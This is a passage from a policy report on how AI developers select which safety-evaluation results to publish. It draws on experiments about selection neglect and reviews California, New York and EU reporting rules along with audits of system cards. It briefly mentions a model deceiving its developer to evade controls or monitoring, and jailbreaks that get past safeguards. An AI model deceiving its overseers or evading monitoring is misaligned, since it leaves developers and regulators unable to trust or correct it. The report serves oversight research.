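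The regulator could also shrink the pool by specifying which results the sender must report. Farina and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who asks all candidates about the same parts of their work experience. Their experiment suggests that cutting the pool from 50 to three would raise the correlation for perfect receivers from 0.39 to 0.73, but cutting it from 10 to three would lower it from 0.82 to 0.73. A ban on selection would be hard to enforce because someone would have to audit how the sender chose her evidence or find a consistent bias over many reports.

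### Silence and the value of experience

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found similar mistakes about silence in a simple game where senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they didn't see. Unravelling therefore stopped short of full disclosure.

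Senders in this game predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. An AI developer that omits a bad result may likewise be guessing correctly how its readers will react. If so, citing the theory that silence looks suspicious is unlikely to persuade it to disclose the result.

Receivers can also fail to question why a sender disclosed information on one subject but not another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment that raised the number of attributes senders could disclose from one to two. Senders then revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be especially suspicious of someone who disclosed one attribute and hid the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. A reader of a system card could make the same mistake if they saw detailed results on cyberattacks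 and didn't wonder why there were none on biological weapons.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Receivers in the urn experiment saw all the sender's balls after every round and still trusted too much, although in many versions they grew more sceptical over time. Their excess trust may have persisted partly because the feedback was hard to learn from. An A from a pool of 50 came from a red urn about half the time, so a receiver who guessed too high would often seem to have been right.

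Readers of AI safety reports get far less feedback than the students did. They rarely see the results a developer left out, and a model's true level of risk may never become clear. Their over-trust could therefore be worse than the students'. But regulators and competing researchers have more expertise than students and more reason to read carefully, so their error could be larger or smaller than the one measured in the laboratory.

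### When the sender chooses where to test

A developer can also use what it already knows to choose which test to run. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, studied this kind of selection with a simplified version of the two-place medical trial from Di Tillio and colleagues' theory. A project consisted of two bins, each with 50 balls that were equally likely to be all red or all blue. Each red ball was worth one point, so the project was worth 0, 50 or 100 points.

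A persuader chose one bin, and a decision-maker saw its colour without knowing which bin it was. She could then implement the project or keep a sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader always wanted her to implement it. He chose blindly in the first 30 rounds and looked into one of the bins before choosing in the next 30. His best strategy then was to show that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue.

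This private look changes what the colour means. If the persuader chose blindly, a red bin implies that the project is worth 75 on average, and a blue one that it is worth 25. If he looked first, red implies only 67. Blue implies 0, because he would show blue only after finding one blue bin and then drawing another. A sophisticated decision-maker should therefore change her choice in two cases, as the figures in the 2019 working-paper version show:

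| Case | Correct choice if the persuader chose blindly | Correct choice if he looked first | Implemented, human persuader | Implemented, robot persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 70 points to keep | Implement | Reject | 51%, then 46% | 65%, then 46% |
| Blue, 10 points to keep | Implement | Reject | 60%, then 43% | 88%, then 37% |

Persuaders followed their best strategy 84% of the time. Decision-makers facing human persuaders moved in the right direction in both cases, but neither change was statistically significant.

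Even so, selection sometimes helped decision-makers. Degan and colleagues calculated average payoffs from players' choices, including those in the sessions with robots. When decision-makers had 10 or 40 points to keep, they earned 2 or 3 points more if the persuader had looked first. When they had 70, they earned about 1.6 points less. This agrees with the theory that selection harms readers more when they need a lot of convincing.

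With 70 points at stake, looking first raised persuaders' calculated rate of implementation from 29% to 34%, although the theory predicts that sophisticated decision-makers would then reject every project. A developer with readers like these would have no reason to ask for a rule against selection, even where the theory predicts that the rule would benefit the developer.

### Knowing about selection and being told about it

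Farina and colleagues told every receiver the size of the pool so that any over-trust would come from misreading selected evidence and not from a wrong belief about how much evidence the sender had. The experiment therefore measures how people adjust to selection they already know about. The fall from 0.82 to 0.64 is the effect of a larger pool, not the effect of disclosing the pool's size to people who didn't know it.

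Telling readers how results were selected could have a larger effect if they would otherwise not think about selection, and a smaller one if they already suspect that a developer has shown only its best results. To test this, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same selected results and tell only one group how the sender chose them.

The robot persuaders in Degan and colleagues' experiment come a little closer to this comparison. All decision-makers in the second half knew that the persuader could look first, but only a robot was certain to follow the selective strategy. With robots, the fall in implementation was significant in both cases. However, most of the difference between the human and robot sessions came from the rounds before persuaders could look. Once they could, implementation rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

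There was also only one robot session, with 18 decision-makers, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit from knowing the rule. Still, some decision-makers chose badly even though they knew the rule for certain. When a robot looked and then showed a blue bin, the project was certain to be worthless, but decision-makers still gave up 10 points for it 37% of the time.

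## Experiments that tell readers how evidence was chosen

Other researchers have made the comparison that the urn experiment lacked. They showed people the same selected evidence and told only some of them about the selection. They used fund advertisements, coloured balls and records of past investments, not AI reports, and their results depend heavily on exactly what they told people.

### Two funds out of thirty

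A large mutual fund company invests savers' money through many funds at once. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, first checked which funds these companies advertise. They put the median performance rank of advertised funds between the 79th and the 100th percentile, whereas random choice would put it near the 50th. Taha (2015), in *Selling the Outlier*, a legal review of such advertisements, attributes high past returns mostly to luck. An investor who sees a company's two best funds therefore learns little about how the company's next fund will perform.

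In their first experiment, Koehler and Mercer showed people an advertisement for two funds from an invented company. Both funds had beaten the US stock market index by several per cent a year. One version said the company ran only those two funds, another gave no number, and a third described them as "2 of 30 funds". People who saw no number rated the company as highly, and were as willing to invest in its next fund, as people who were told there were only two. They read the advertisement as if nobody had selected the funds. People who saw "2 of 30" discounted the returns heavily. According to Taha, they were no more willing to invest than people whose advertisement contained no returns at all. Financial professionals, like novices, overlooked selection unless the advertisement made it obvious.

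The second experiment used a real company, Fidelity, and two of its growth funds. Some participants also read a reminder that Fidelity runs 30 growth funds. They were less willing than the other participants to invest in a new Fidelity fund and less likely to expect it to beat the index. The reminder contained hardly any new information for them. All but one participant agreed that Fidelity probably advertises funds with better-than-average records, and people without the reminder did not think that it ran fewer funds. Participants already knew enough to discount the advertisement but didn't use that knowledge until prompted.

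Disclosure can therefore tell readers something they didn't know or remind them of something they did. The ten-evaluation example covers only the first effect, because its naive readers' average belief that the model is safe stays at 0.77 even if the developer discloses that the three passes are the best of ten. Suppose half of readers are naive at first, and half of them start to think properly about the missing seven when they read "the best three of ten". The average belief across all readers would then fall from 0.68 to 0.57, compared with 0.64 if the disclosure reminded nobody.

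The reminder made no significant difference to willingness to invest among participants with below-median statistical reasoning. Taha suspects that ordinary consumers would respond less than business students and expert investors did, and warns that a count could backfire because people might take a large number of users as a sign that a product works. Similarly, readers might take a line such as "we ran 400 evaluations" as proof of thoroughness, when it should make them wonder about the results they can't see.

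### Knowing the rule but ignoring what is missing

People sometimes need a reminder even when they know the exact selection rule. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer had drawn each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

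In one round, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were missing. The computer would have shown them if they had been above 100, so each must have been 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The best estimate of the average of all six was therefore (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110. A control group had the same information, but saw the missing numbers on the screen as 70s. Their estimates averaged 110, while those of participants who had to infer the missing numbers averaged 119.

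Enke measured this error on a scale from 0, for a fully correct estimate, to 1, for someone who simply averages the visible numbers. The mean over all eight rounds was about 0.5, but 87% of the participants who answered consistently enough to classify were at exactly 0 or 1. The urn experiment did not show whether receivers were a mixture of naive and sophisticated people or all adjusted partially, and this result favours a mixture. However, almost half of the participants followed no consistent pattern, and they too neglected selection on average.

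Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked for the expected average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants should still have moved their estimates towards 100 to account for the missing numbers, but many just averaged the numbers they saw. They seem to have forgotten the missing numbers entirely.

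Enke also varied how hard the visible numbers were to work with. The correction stayed equally easy, because any missing number had to be a 70 if the participant had guessed high. In the simple version a participant might see four 130s, and in the complex one 150, 104, 148 and 114. People ignored the missing numbers more in the complex version, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale, even though they spent longer on it. Drawing two numbers instead of six reduced the error by a similar amount. If the same is true of safety reports, a reader comparing dozens of scores in different units will be less likely to think about missing scores.

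A one-line on-screen hint to also pay attention to the draws they could not see lowered participants' mean error from 0.5 to 0.3 and their median error from 0.5 to 0.1. Another group first completed six tasks and learned the true answers as they went, but neglected the unseen draws just as much afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke also showed participants other people's estimates from the same evidence, and few changed their minds.

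### A vague notice compared with the exact rule

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) directly compared different amounts of disclosure. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls (returning each one before the next draw), showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held.

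One group of 62 students knew this rule. A second group of the same size knew only that they would see some of the five draws, and a third did not know that any draws might be hidden. The rule makes every urn look much redder than it is:

| Red balls in the urn | Average number of red balls shown per round | Average number of blue balls shown per round | Red share of the balls shown |
|---|---|---|---|
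| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 53% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.3 | 87% |
| 60% | 3 | 0.2 | 94% |

Students who took the visible balls at face value would usually have guessed 60%. The group that knew the rule guessed 60% in 31% of cases, close to the correct share of one third. The figure was 53% for the group with the vague notice and 57% for the group with no notice. Telling students that some draws were missing therefore made little difference unless they knew which ones.

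The students with the vague notice were also as confident as those who knew the rule, and became more confident over the ten rounds. They should have noticed a problem, because they often saw almost nothing but red balls and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. A background in statistics didn't help either. López-Pérez and colleagues ran only one session for each group, so other differences between the sessions might have affected the results, but a gap of more than 20 percentage points is large.

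The exact rule probably worked so well because it was easy to apply: the computer showed every red ball, so students could ignore the blue ones and count the red. About half a red ball per round meant an urn with 10% red balls, two meant 40%, and three meant 60%. An AI developer could make a report equally easy to read by promising to publish every evaluation the model failed and stating how many it ran. Readers would then know that the model passed all the others. "The best three of ten" is just as exact, but if all three are passes, readers can't tell how the model did on the other seven.

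Readers may not become suspicious even when they can see that something is missing. In the earlier game where senders had one or two attributes to disclose, each attribute was a number from 1 to 5. Farina and Leccese (2025) report in *Hiding a Flaw?* that receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of the five numbers, in both versions. Receivers therefore inferred almost nothing from the sender's silence.

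### When readers can't work out the answer themselves

In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) gave people a harder problem. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants could see one die before deciding whether to invest. They also had records of past projects, but only those that other people had invested in after seeing a different die.

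If your die shows an 8, the other two must add up to at least 14 for the project to succeed, which happens 28% of the time. But if earlier investors backed only projects where their own die showed a 9 or a 10, 65% of the recorded projects with an 8 on your die would have succeeded, because most of the failures were projects that nobody backed. A naive investor would therefore estimate the chance of success at 65%.

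In a Berlin laboratory, Barron and colleagues fully explained to 192 participants in four groups how dice determined a project's success. In the last five rounds, people who saw records of all projects chose to invest for 28% of the possible die values, compared with 36% for people who saw only the projects that others had backed. The share was 42% when one of the earlier investors was a computer that could see all three dice and so backed only winners. Better-informed selection therefore made the records more misleading. This is worrying for AI reports because a developer usually knows far more about its model than its readers do.

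Another group did not receive the description of the dice and invested even more often than the comparable group that did. Explaining how the data arose seems to have reduced the error, though it didn't remove it.

Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler version online with 1,000 people. They compared each person's investments with the choices that person made when told the correct chances of success and when told the chances a naive reader would infer. In the main group, about 80% behaved at least partly as if they believed the naive chances. Answering leading questions before investing did not help. Neither did a second table that summarized how many projects earlier investors had backed, which made it clearer that some were missing. Reducing the number of dice from three to two raised the average from −0.09 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is naive and 1 is correct, which is still closer to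 naive.

"2 of 30 funds" worked very well, but the second table didn't work at all. One likely reason is that investors who distrusted the fund advertisement could ignore the returns and treat the company as an ordinary one. People who distrusted the records of past projects had to calculate the chances from the dice, and most probably found it easier to use the records. A reminder is more likely to help readers who can easily judge without the selected evidence.

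### Warnings in advertisements

US regulators have often relied on general warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires fund advertisements that show past returns to state that "past performance does not guarantee future results". Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested this wording on an advertisement for an invented fund with a good record. People who saw the warning expected the same future returns as people who didn't see it, and were just as willing to invest.

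The three researchers also tested a stronger version, which advised readers not to expect the performance to continue and explained that funds that beat their peers generally don't keep doing so and that strong performance is often due to chance. This version lowered expectations and willingness to invest by 12% to 23%, depending on the measure.

In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) studied why the standard warning fails. In the first of their seven experiments, 167 people imagined investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two funds with equal average returns. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's had followed no pattern. Across all seven experiments, people preferred funds with longer winning runs even when the SEC's warning was present. They understood the warning but misapplied it. A stronger, less ambiguous warning weakened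 the preference only if it directly addressed the belief that winning runs continue.

An investor can accept the standard warning that past returns guarantee nothing and still think that they make future success likely. Similarly, readers of a safety report can accept its warning that "evaluations cannot rule out every risk" and still assume that the results on the page are typical.

The SEC's warning doesn't mention selection, but warnings that do mention it have also performed poorly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the US, commissioned tests of advertisements with glowing customer testimonials. Taha reports that in one test, 44% to 71% of participants thought a dietary supplement would help at least half of the people who tried it, even though the advertisements carried prominent, strongly worded disclaimers that the testimonials weren't typical. In 2009,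 the FTC stopped treating such disclaimers as sufficient protection for advertisers.

The FTC now generally expects advertisers who use unusual results to state the typical result as well. A test with a weight-loss programme suggests that stating the typical result is more effective. When the testimonials described losses of 24 to 36 pounds, 67% of participants thought that new users could expect to lose at least 20. That share fell to 46% after the researchers added that the average user loses about 10 pounds in three months. When the testimonials described losses of 48 to 72 pounds, the share expecting a loss of at least 40 fell from 39% to 10%, but 42% still expected at least 20. Some of them may have been thinking of a period longer than three months, so their answers were not necessarily wrong.

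An equivalent line in a safety report would give the overall pass rate next to the results the developer chose to feature. Readers could then judge roughly how far to correct for the selection, which they can't do from a disclaimer or a count of evaluations. But the weight-loss test suggests that the featured results would still sway many readers.

### Correcting too much

Readers who learn about selection may also discount the evidence too heavily. The "2 of 30" group in Koehler and Mercer's first experiment seems to have ignored the returns completely. That is sensible if the returns were mostly luck, but ignoring AI evaluation results in the same way could be a serious mistake.

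Suppose a developer discloses that three passes are the best three results of ten. With the tests in the ten-evaluation example, nearly every model would get three passes, so readers should keep their belief that the model is safe at 0.50. The harder test from earlier is one that a safe model passes half the time and an unsafe one a tenth of the time. On ten such tests, a safe model has a 95% chance of at least three passes, and an unsafe one has only a 7% chance. The three passes should then raise the reader's belief from 0.50 to 0.93. A reader who dismisses them as cherry-picked and stays at 0.50 trusts the report far too little, and is much further from the right answer than a naive reader, who would reach 0.99.

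The developer's disclosure is identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from it how much to discount the results. They would also need to know how often unsafe models pass these tests.

Taha argues that regulators should consider banning advertisements of atypical results, partly because a testimonial proves only that at least one person got that result. This argument is weaker for AI evaluations, because even the best three of ten results can be strong evidence if the tests are hard. A ban would take that evidence away from readers who know how to use it.

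In these experiments, people corrected too little for selection much more often than too much. The students who knew the exact rule in López-Pérez and colleagues' experiment were about right on average. Enke's participants still ignored some of the missing numbers after the hint. In Barron and colleagues' main online group, only 3.5% invested less than they did when they knew the correct chances. But fund companies and anonymous computers may not provoke much hostility. Readers who already distrust an AI company might be quicker to dismiss everything it publishes once they learn it has been selective.

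### Readers of AI reports

No experiment appears to have tested these disclosures on readers of system cards, benchmark claims or safety cases. The effect on them could be larger or smaller than in the experiments with funds and urns.

Specialist readers may not need a reminder that results can be selected. Mowshowitz, for example, considered whether Anthropic had left out the worst results. Such readers would benefit mainly from facts, such as the number of tests and the rule for choosing which to show. But general suspicion is not enough. Nearly all participants in the Fidelity experiment knew that the company advertises its better funds, and the advertisement still influenced them. The financial professionals did no better without help, so we shouldn't assume that regulators and researchers will correct for selection just because they are experts.

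The length of the reports probably makes neglect worse. Readers of a system card have to make sense of many unfamiliar tests before they can think about missing ones. Enke's participants made more mistakes even when the only added difficulty was that the numbers they had to average were less convenient.

Where the disclosure appears also matters. Koehler and Mercer put the number of funds in the advertisement itself, and Enke put the hint on the screen where people entered their answers. A developer that gives the number of evaluations only in an appendix can't expect the same effect. Journalists may also drop the number, just as the words "in small ways" nearly disappeared from the story about chemical weapons.

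Readers of AI safety reports also have less background knowledge than investors do. Most investors know roughly what an ordinary fund earns, but few people know how an ordinary model, let alone an unsafe one, would score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Readers may therefore rely on the printed results even after learning that the developer selected them, as Barron and colleagues' participants relied on the records. Printing the scores of earlier models, or of a model known to be unsafe, next to each result might help.

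Developers have a reason not to volunteer this information. People who read the reminder about Fidelity's 30 funds thought the company less successful and less trustworthy than people who saw only the advertisement. Readers might judge a candid AI developer in the same way if its competitors disclosed nothing. But they might also give it credit for disclosing the selection.

Researchers could settle some of these questions by giving different groups of readers the same system card with different disclosures about how the results were selected. They would need at least two sets of results, one in which the passes are very weak evidence and one in which they are strong evidence even after selection. With only the first set, they couldn't distinguish readers who weigh the evidence carefully from readers who distrust everything.

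## What AI reporting rules require and what published reports contain

Laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Neither law requires developers to list the evaluations they ran but left out, or to explain how they chose the ones they included. Voluntary standards call for far more detail about each published result, but mostly don't cover unpublished ones. Researchers who checked published reports found large gaps even in the details these standards call for.

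### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm DWT. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

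When one of these developers releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can do this in a system card. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control.

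This leaves the developer with a lot of discretion. The duty covers only assessments conducted under the developer's framework, which the developer writes itself. It also requires only a summary, which need not mention every evaluation. A developer that ran ten evaluations of biological risk could apparently describe them as one assessment, give three results and state a conclusion. The text does not require it to disclose that it ran ten or explain why it picked those three. Of the five reporting rules in the table, this one is closest to free choice of results.

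The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A court might find three true results misleading if the developer hid seven bad ones, but outsiders would seldom learn about those seven. An employee might reveal them. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation group METR, California-based staff have legal protection if they report such violations to the government.

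Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But these rules don't require a developer to explain why it left a bad result out of the original text. A reviewer with access to the unredacted report, as METR has had in some cases, wouldn't find the omitted result there either.

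Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a change to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Because the state receives only a summary, a developer could leave out individual results there too.

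Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer doesn't have to report such a test result as an incident.

SB 53 could still help a developer make its selection rule believable. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in the framework to publish every evaluation of biological risk would therefore be something like the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. The promise would be fairly weak, because the developer could change its framework and take up to 30 days to publish the change. The maximum fine is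 also less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework, and someone would have to discover the breach before the developer could be fined.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's online edition of the law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists an effective date of January 1, 2027.

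The amendments brought the act close to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same public summaries, contains the same ban on misleading statements and allows the same redactions. Neither law addresses unreported evaluations or the choice of results. Large developers in New York must also file a "disclosure statement" with the state, which gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but no information about tests.

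New York's rules on reporting to the regulator are somewhat stricter. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. They must also submit summaries of internal risks every three months, unless the regulator agrees to a different schedule. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For selective reporting, the most important difference between the New York and California laws may be the regulator's power to make rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the act, while the California agency has no such broad power. The department could perhaps require each public summary to state the number of evaluations behind it, without waiting for a new law. It's less clear whether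 the department could require developers to publish every result, since the act requires only summaries.

In April 2026, DWT said both state laws could be prime targets of a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance another way. The EU has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen expected the European Commission to begin enforcing it in August 2026.

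The Code gives outside evaluators a larger role than the state laws do. In California, a developer must describe how it uses third parties and summarize the extent of their involvement. Under the Code, signatories must have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". The evaluators should have adequate time before release, for which the Code recommends at least 20 business days, and adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards. They should also get adequate documentation, which may include earlier test results. An evaluator who saw those results could notice if the developer later omitted one from a public report, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent her from saying so.

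The EU's AI Office can also ask developers for information and for access to run its own evaluations. According to official guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, developers outside the Code should expect more of these requests. A regulator can therefore ask about missing results, which an ordinary reader can't do. Kodama and Chen don't mention a duty to list unreported evaluations, but their guide covers only the key provisions of a much longer document.

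### Voluntary standards

STREAM, proposed in 2025, is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) summarizes its 28 criteria. The criteria cover which exact model versions the developer tested and how many times it ran each test, which makes it harder to rerun a test and publish only the best score without saying so. They also cover what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered these in advance. But the criteria apply only to tests that appear in the report, so a developer could meet all of them for three published tests and never mention seven others.

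*Evaluation Cards* comes closer to covering selection because it includes a question about unreported runs on earlier model versions. However, its working platform fills in the cards automatically from published documents and databases, and leaves decisions with no published trace to other records, such as registries of planned tests. The platform has a field for a link to such a registration, but the field was empty for every result in a June 2026 survey of public results.

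The platform does display some omissions. In a summary view for policymakers, a card might include the line "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The warning appears next to the score, as "2 of 30 funds" did in the fund advertisement. It could remind readers that information is missing, but researchers have not yet tested whether it changes what they believe. It also covers only missing details about published scores, not scores that were left out.

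*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for describing the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, what conflicts of interest they faced and who reviewed their work. The template includes a "selection process", but this refers to the choice of evaluators, not of results. A completed card could still help readers guess how much selection of results to expect, for example by showing that the developer had picked and paid the evaluator.

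The 2026 guide from ISED is part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. It lists the minimum that evaluators should report: the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends "selective disclosure", which in the guide means withholding dangerous details. Economists use the same phrase for showing only favourable evidence.

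ISED advises developers to share more with governments than with the public. A developer could apply this advice when it discloses its selection by giving the regulator a full list of evaluations and the public a count, although ISED does not ask for either in its guide. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting formats may encourage gaming.

### What audits of published reports can detect

Someone who has only the system card can't tell whether the developer hid a bad result, cut a good one to save space or never ran the test. Researchers who studied antidepressants could distinguish these cases because the FDA had its own records of the trials. Nobody has a comparable record of AI evaluations. Audits of AI reports can therefore show how much information is missing, but missing information doesn't prove that developers chose the results in their own favour.

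Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. In most cases two analysts scored each test separately, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, partly or fully, for at least one test. The best-documented single test in each report met far fewer: 5 of 19 applicable criteria for Gemini, 11 of 20 for o3, and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

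Two of the examples show how a missing detail can make a model look safer. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one of the tests, the experts had answered a harder version.)

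The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so there seemed to be no progress. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later used a harder version that required models to select every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the o3 report alone would have missed this increase. This isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide it, because OpenAI disclosed the format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report.

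Staufer and colleagues scored a broader sample of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They rated nine kinds of context from 0 (missing) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating the evaluation's limitations (1.30) and lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes payment and the choice of evaluators. Only seven of the 20 specified what access or other resources the evaluators had. The scores measure only how openly a report describes the evaluation, so a report could get full marks for outside review by stating that there was none and justifying its absence.

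Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international statements and company policies. Eight called for reporting on the integrity of evaluations, and two called for reporting on evaluators' access and resources. Of the six sets of regulations, only the EU's called for all nine kinds of context, though this finding is based on a draft of the Code.

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, reports by far the largest survey, covering 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacks at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The most commonly missing settings are the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

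Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none. This comparison is fairer than most because the models and benchmarks match. However, leaving out a setting such as temperature doesn't make a model look safer, so the gap is better evidence of developers' habits than of bias in their results.

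Readers could check for bias by comparing developers' scores with independent ones, but they rarely have both. In the survey, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 51.9% of 181 groups of results where several organizations reported the same metric, scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. That figure doesn't show whether developers' scores were more flattering. Different settings could explain many of the differences, and the threshold doesn't allow for chance variation.

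Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of models acting as agents. This is mildly reassuring, but the survey draws heavily on leaderboards and shared databases, so it provides little evidence about the private evaluations that make up much of a system card.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can also choose whether to publish results from before or after they add safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards answers 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly, and the released version refuses nearly all of them. If the developer publishes only the refusal rate, the model looks harmless, although anyone who found a jailbreak could get the answers. If it publishes only the 80% score, readers can't tell how well the safeguards protect against ordinary misuse.

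In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, reviewed what companies had published, mostly about models from 2024.

| Developer and models | What Bowen and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results from before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results from a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often it refused; none from after safeguards |
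| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Tests of dangerous capabilities only after safeguards |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and similar risks, which didn't say which version Meta had tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | A brief test of how often the released model complied with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety evaluation |

The gap was most serious for Google. Customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on their own data without restrictions, which according to Bowen and colleagues made the safeguards trivial to remove. Results measured with safeguards in place are therefore weak evidence of what a determined user could do. The same argument applies to Meta, which released Llama's weights for anyone to download and modify.

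Outside evaluators mostly couldn't fill this gap. Bowen and colleagues found that these evaluators had generally tested models with safeguards in place, perhaps because companies hadn't given them any other version. The EU Code's provision for access to versions with few safeguards could change this. The Code's second draft also required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Neither state law mentions this comparison.

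A rule requiring both results would leave the developer less room to choose. It would also be easier to enforce than a ban on selection, because an auditor can see that one of the two numbers is missing without knowing about the developer's other tests. Bowen and colleagues would let companies share sensitive details only with governments, but would still require them to tell the public whether a model had crossed a stated threshold.

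### How developers interpret and present their results

Readers can have a complete set of results and still not know why the developer thinks the results show a model is safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025), Stein-Perlman criticized the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 for not explaining this. OpenAI said o3 had not quite reached its threshold for high biological risk. But o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI didn't explain why it set the threshold above that level.

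Stein-Perlman also argued that developers were underestimating their models by testing them badly. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts at each task. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with better methods. Stein-Perlman described these as hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common the problem was.

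Reporting a model's highest score from several attempts can be the cautious choice. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so a developer that wanted to look safe would report a single weak attempt. A regulator who banned best-of-several scores would therefore make some safety tests less informative. Whichever score the developer reports, readers need to know how many attempts the model had.

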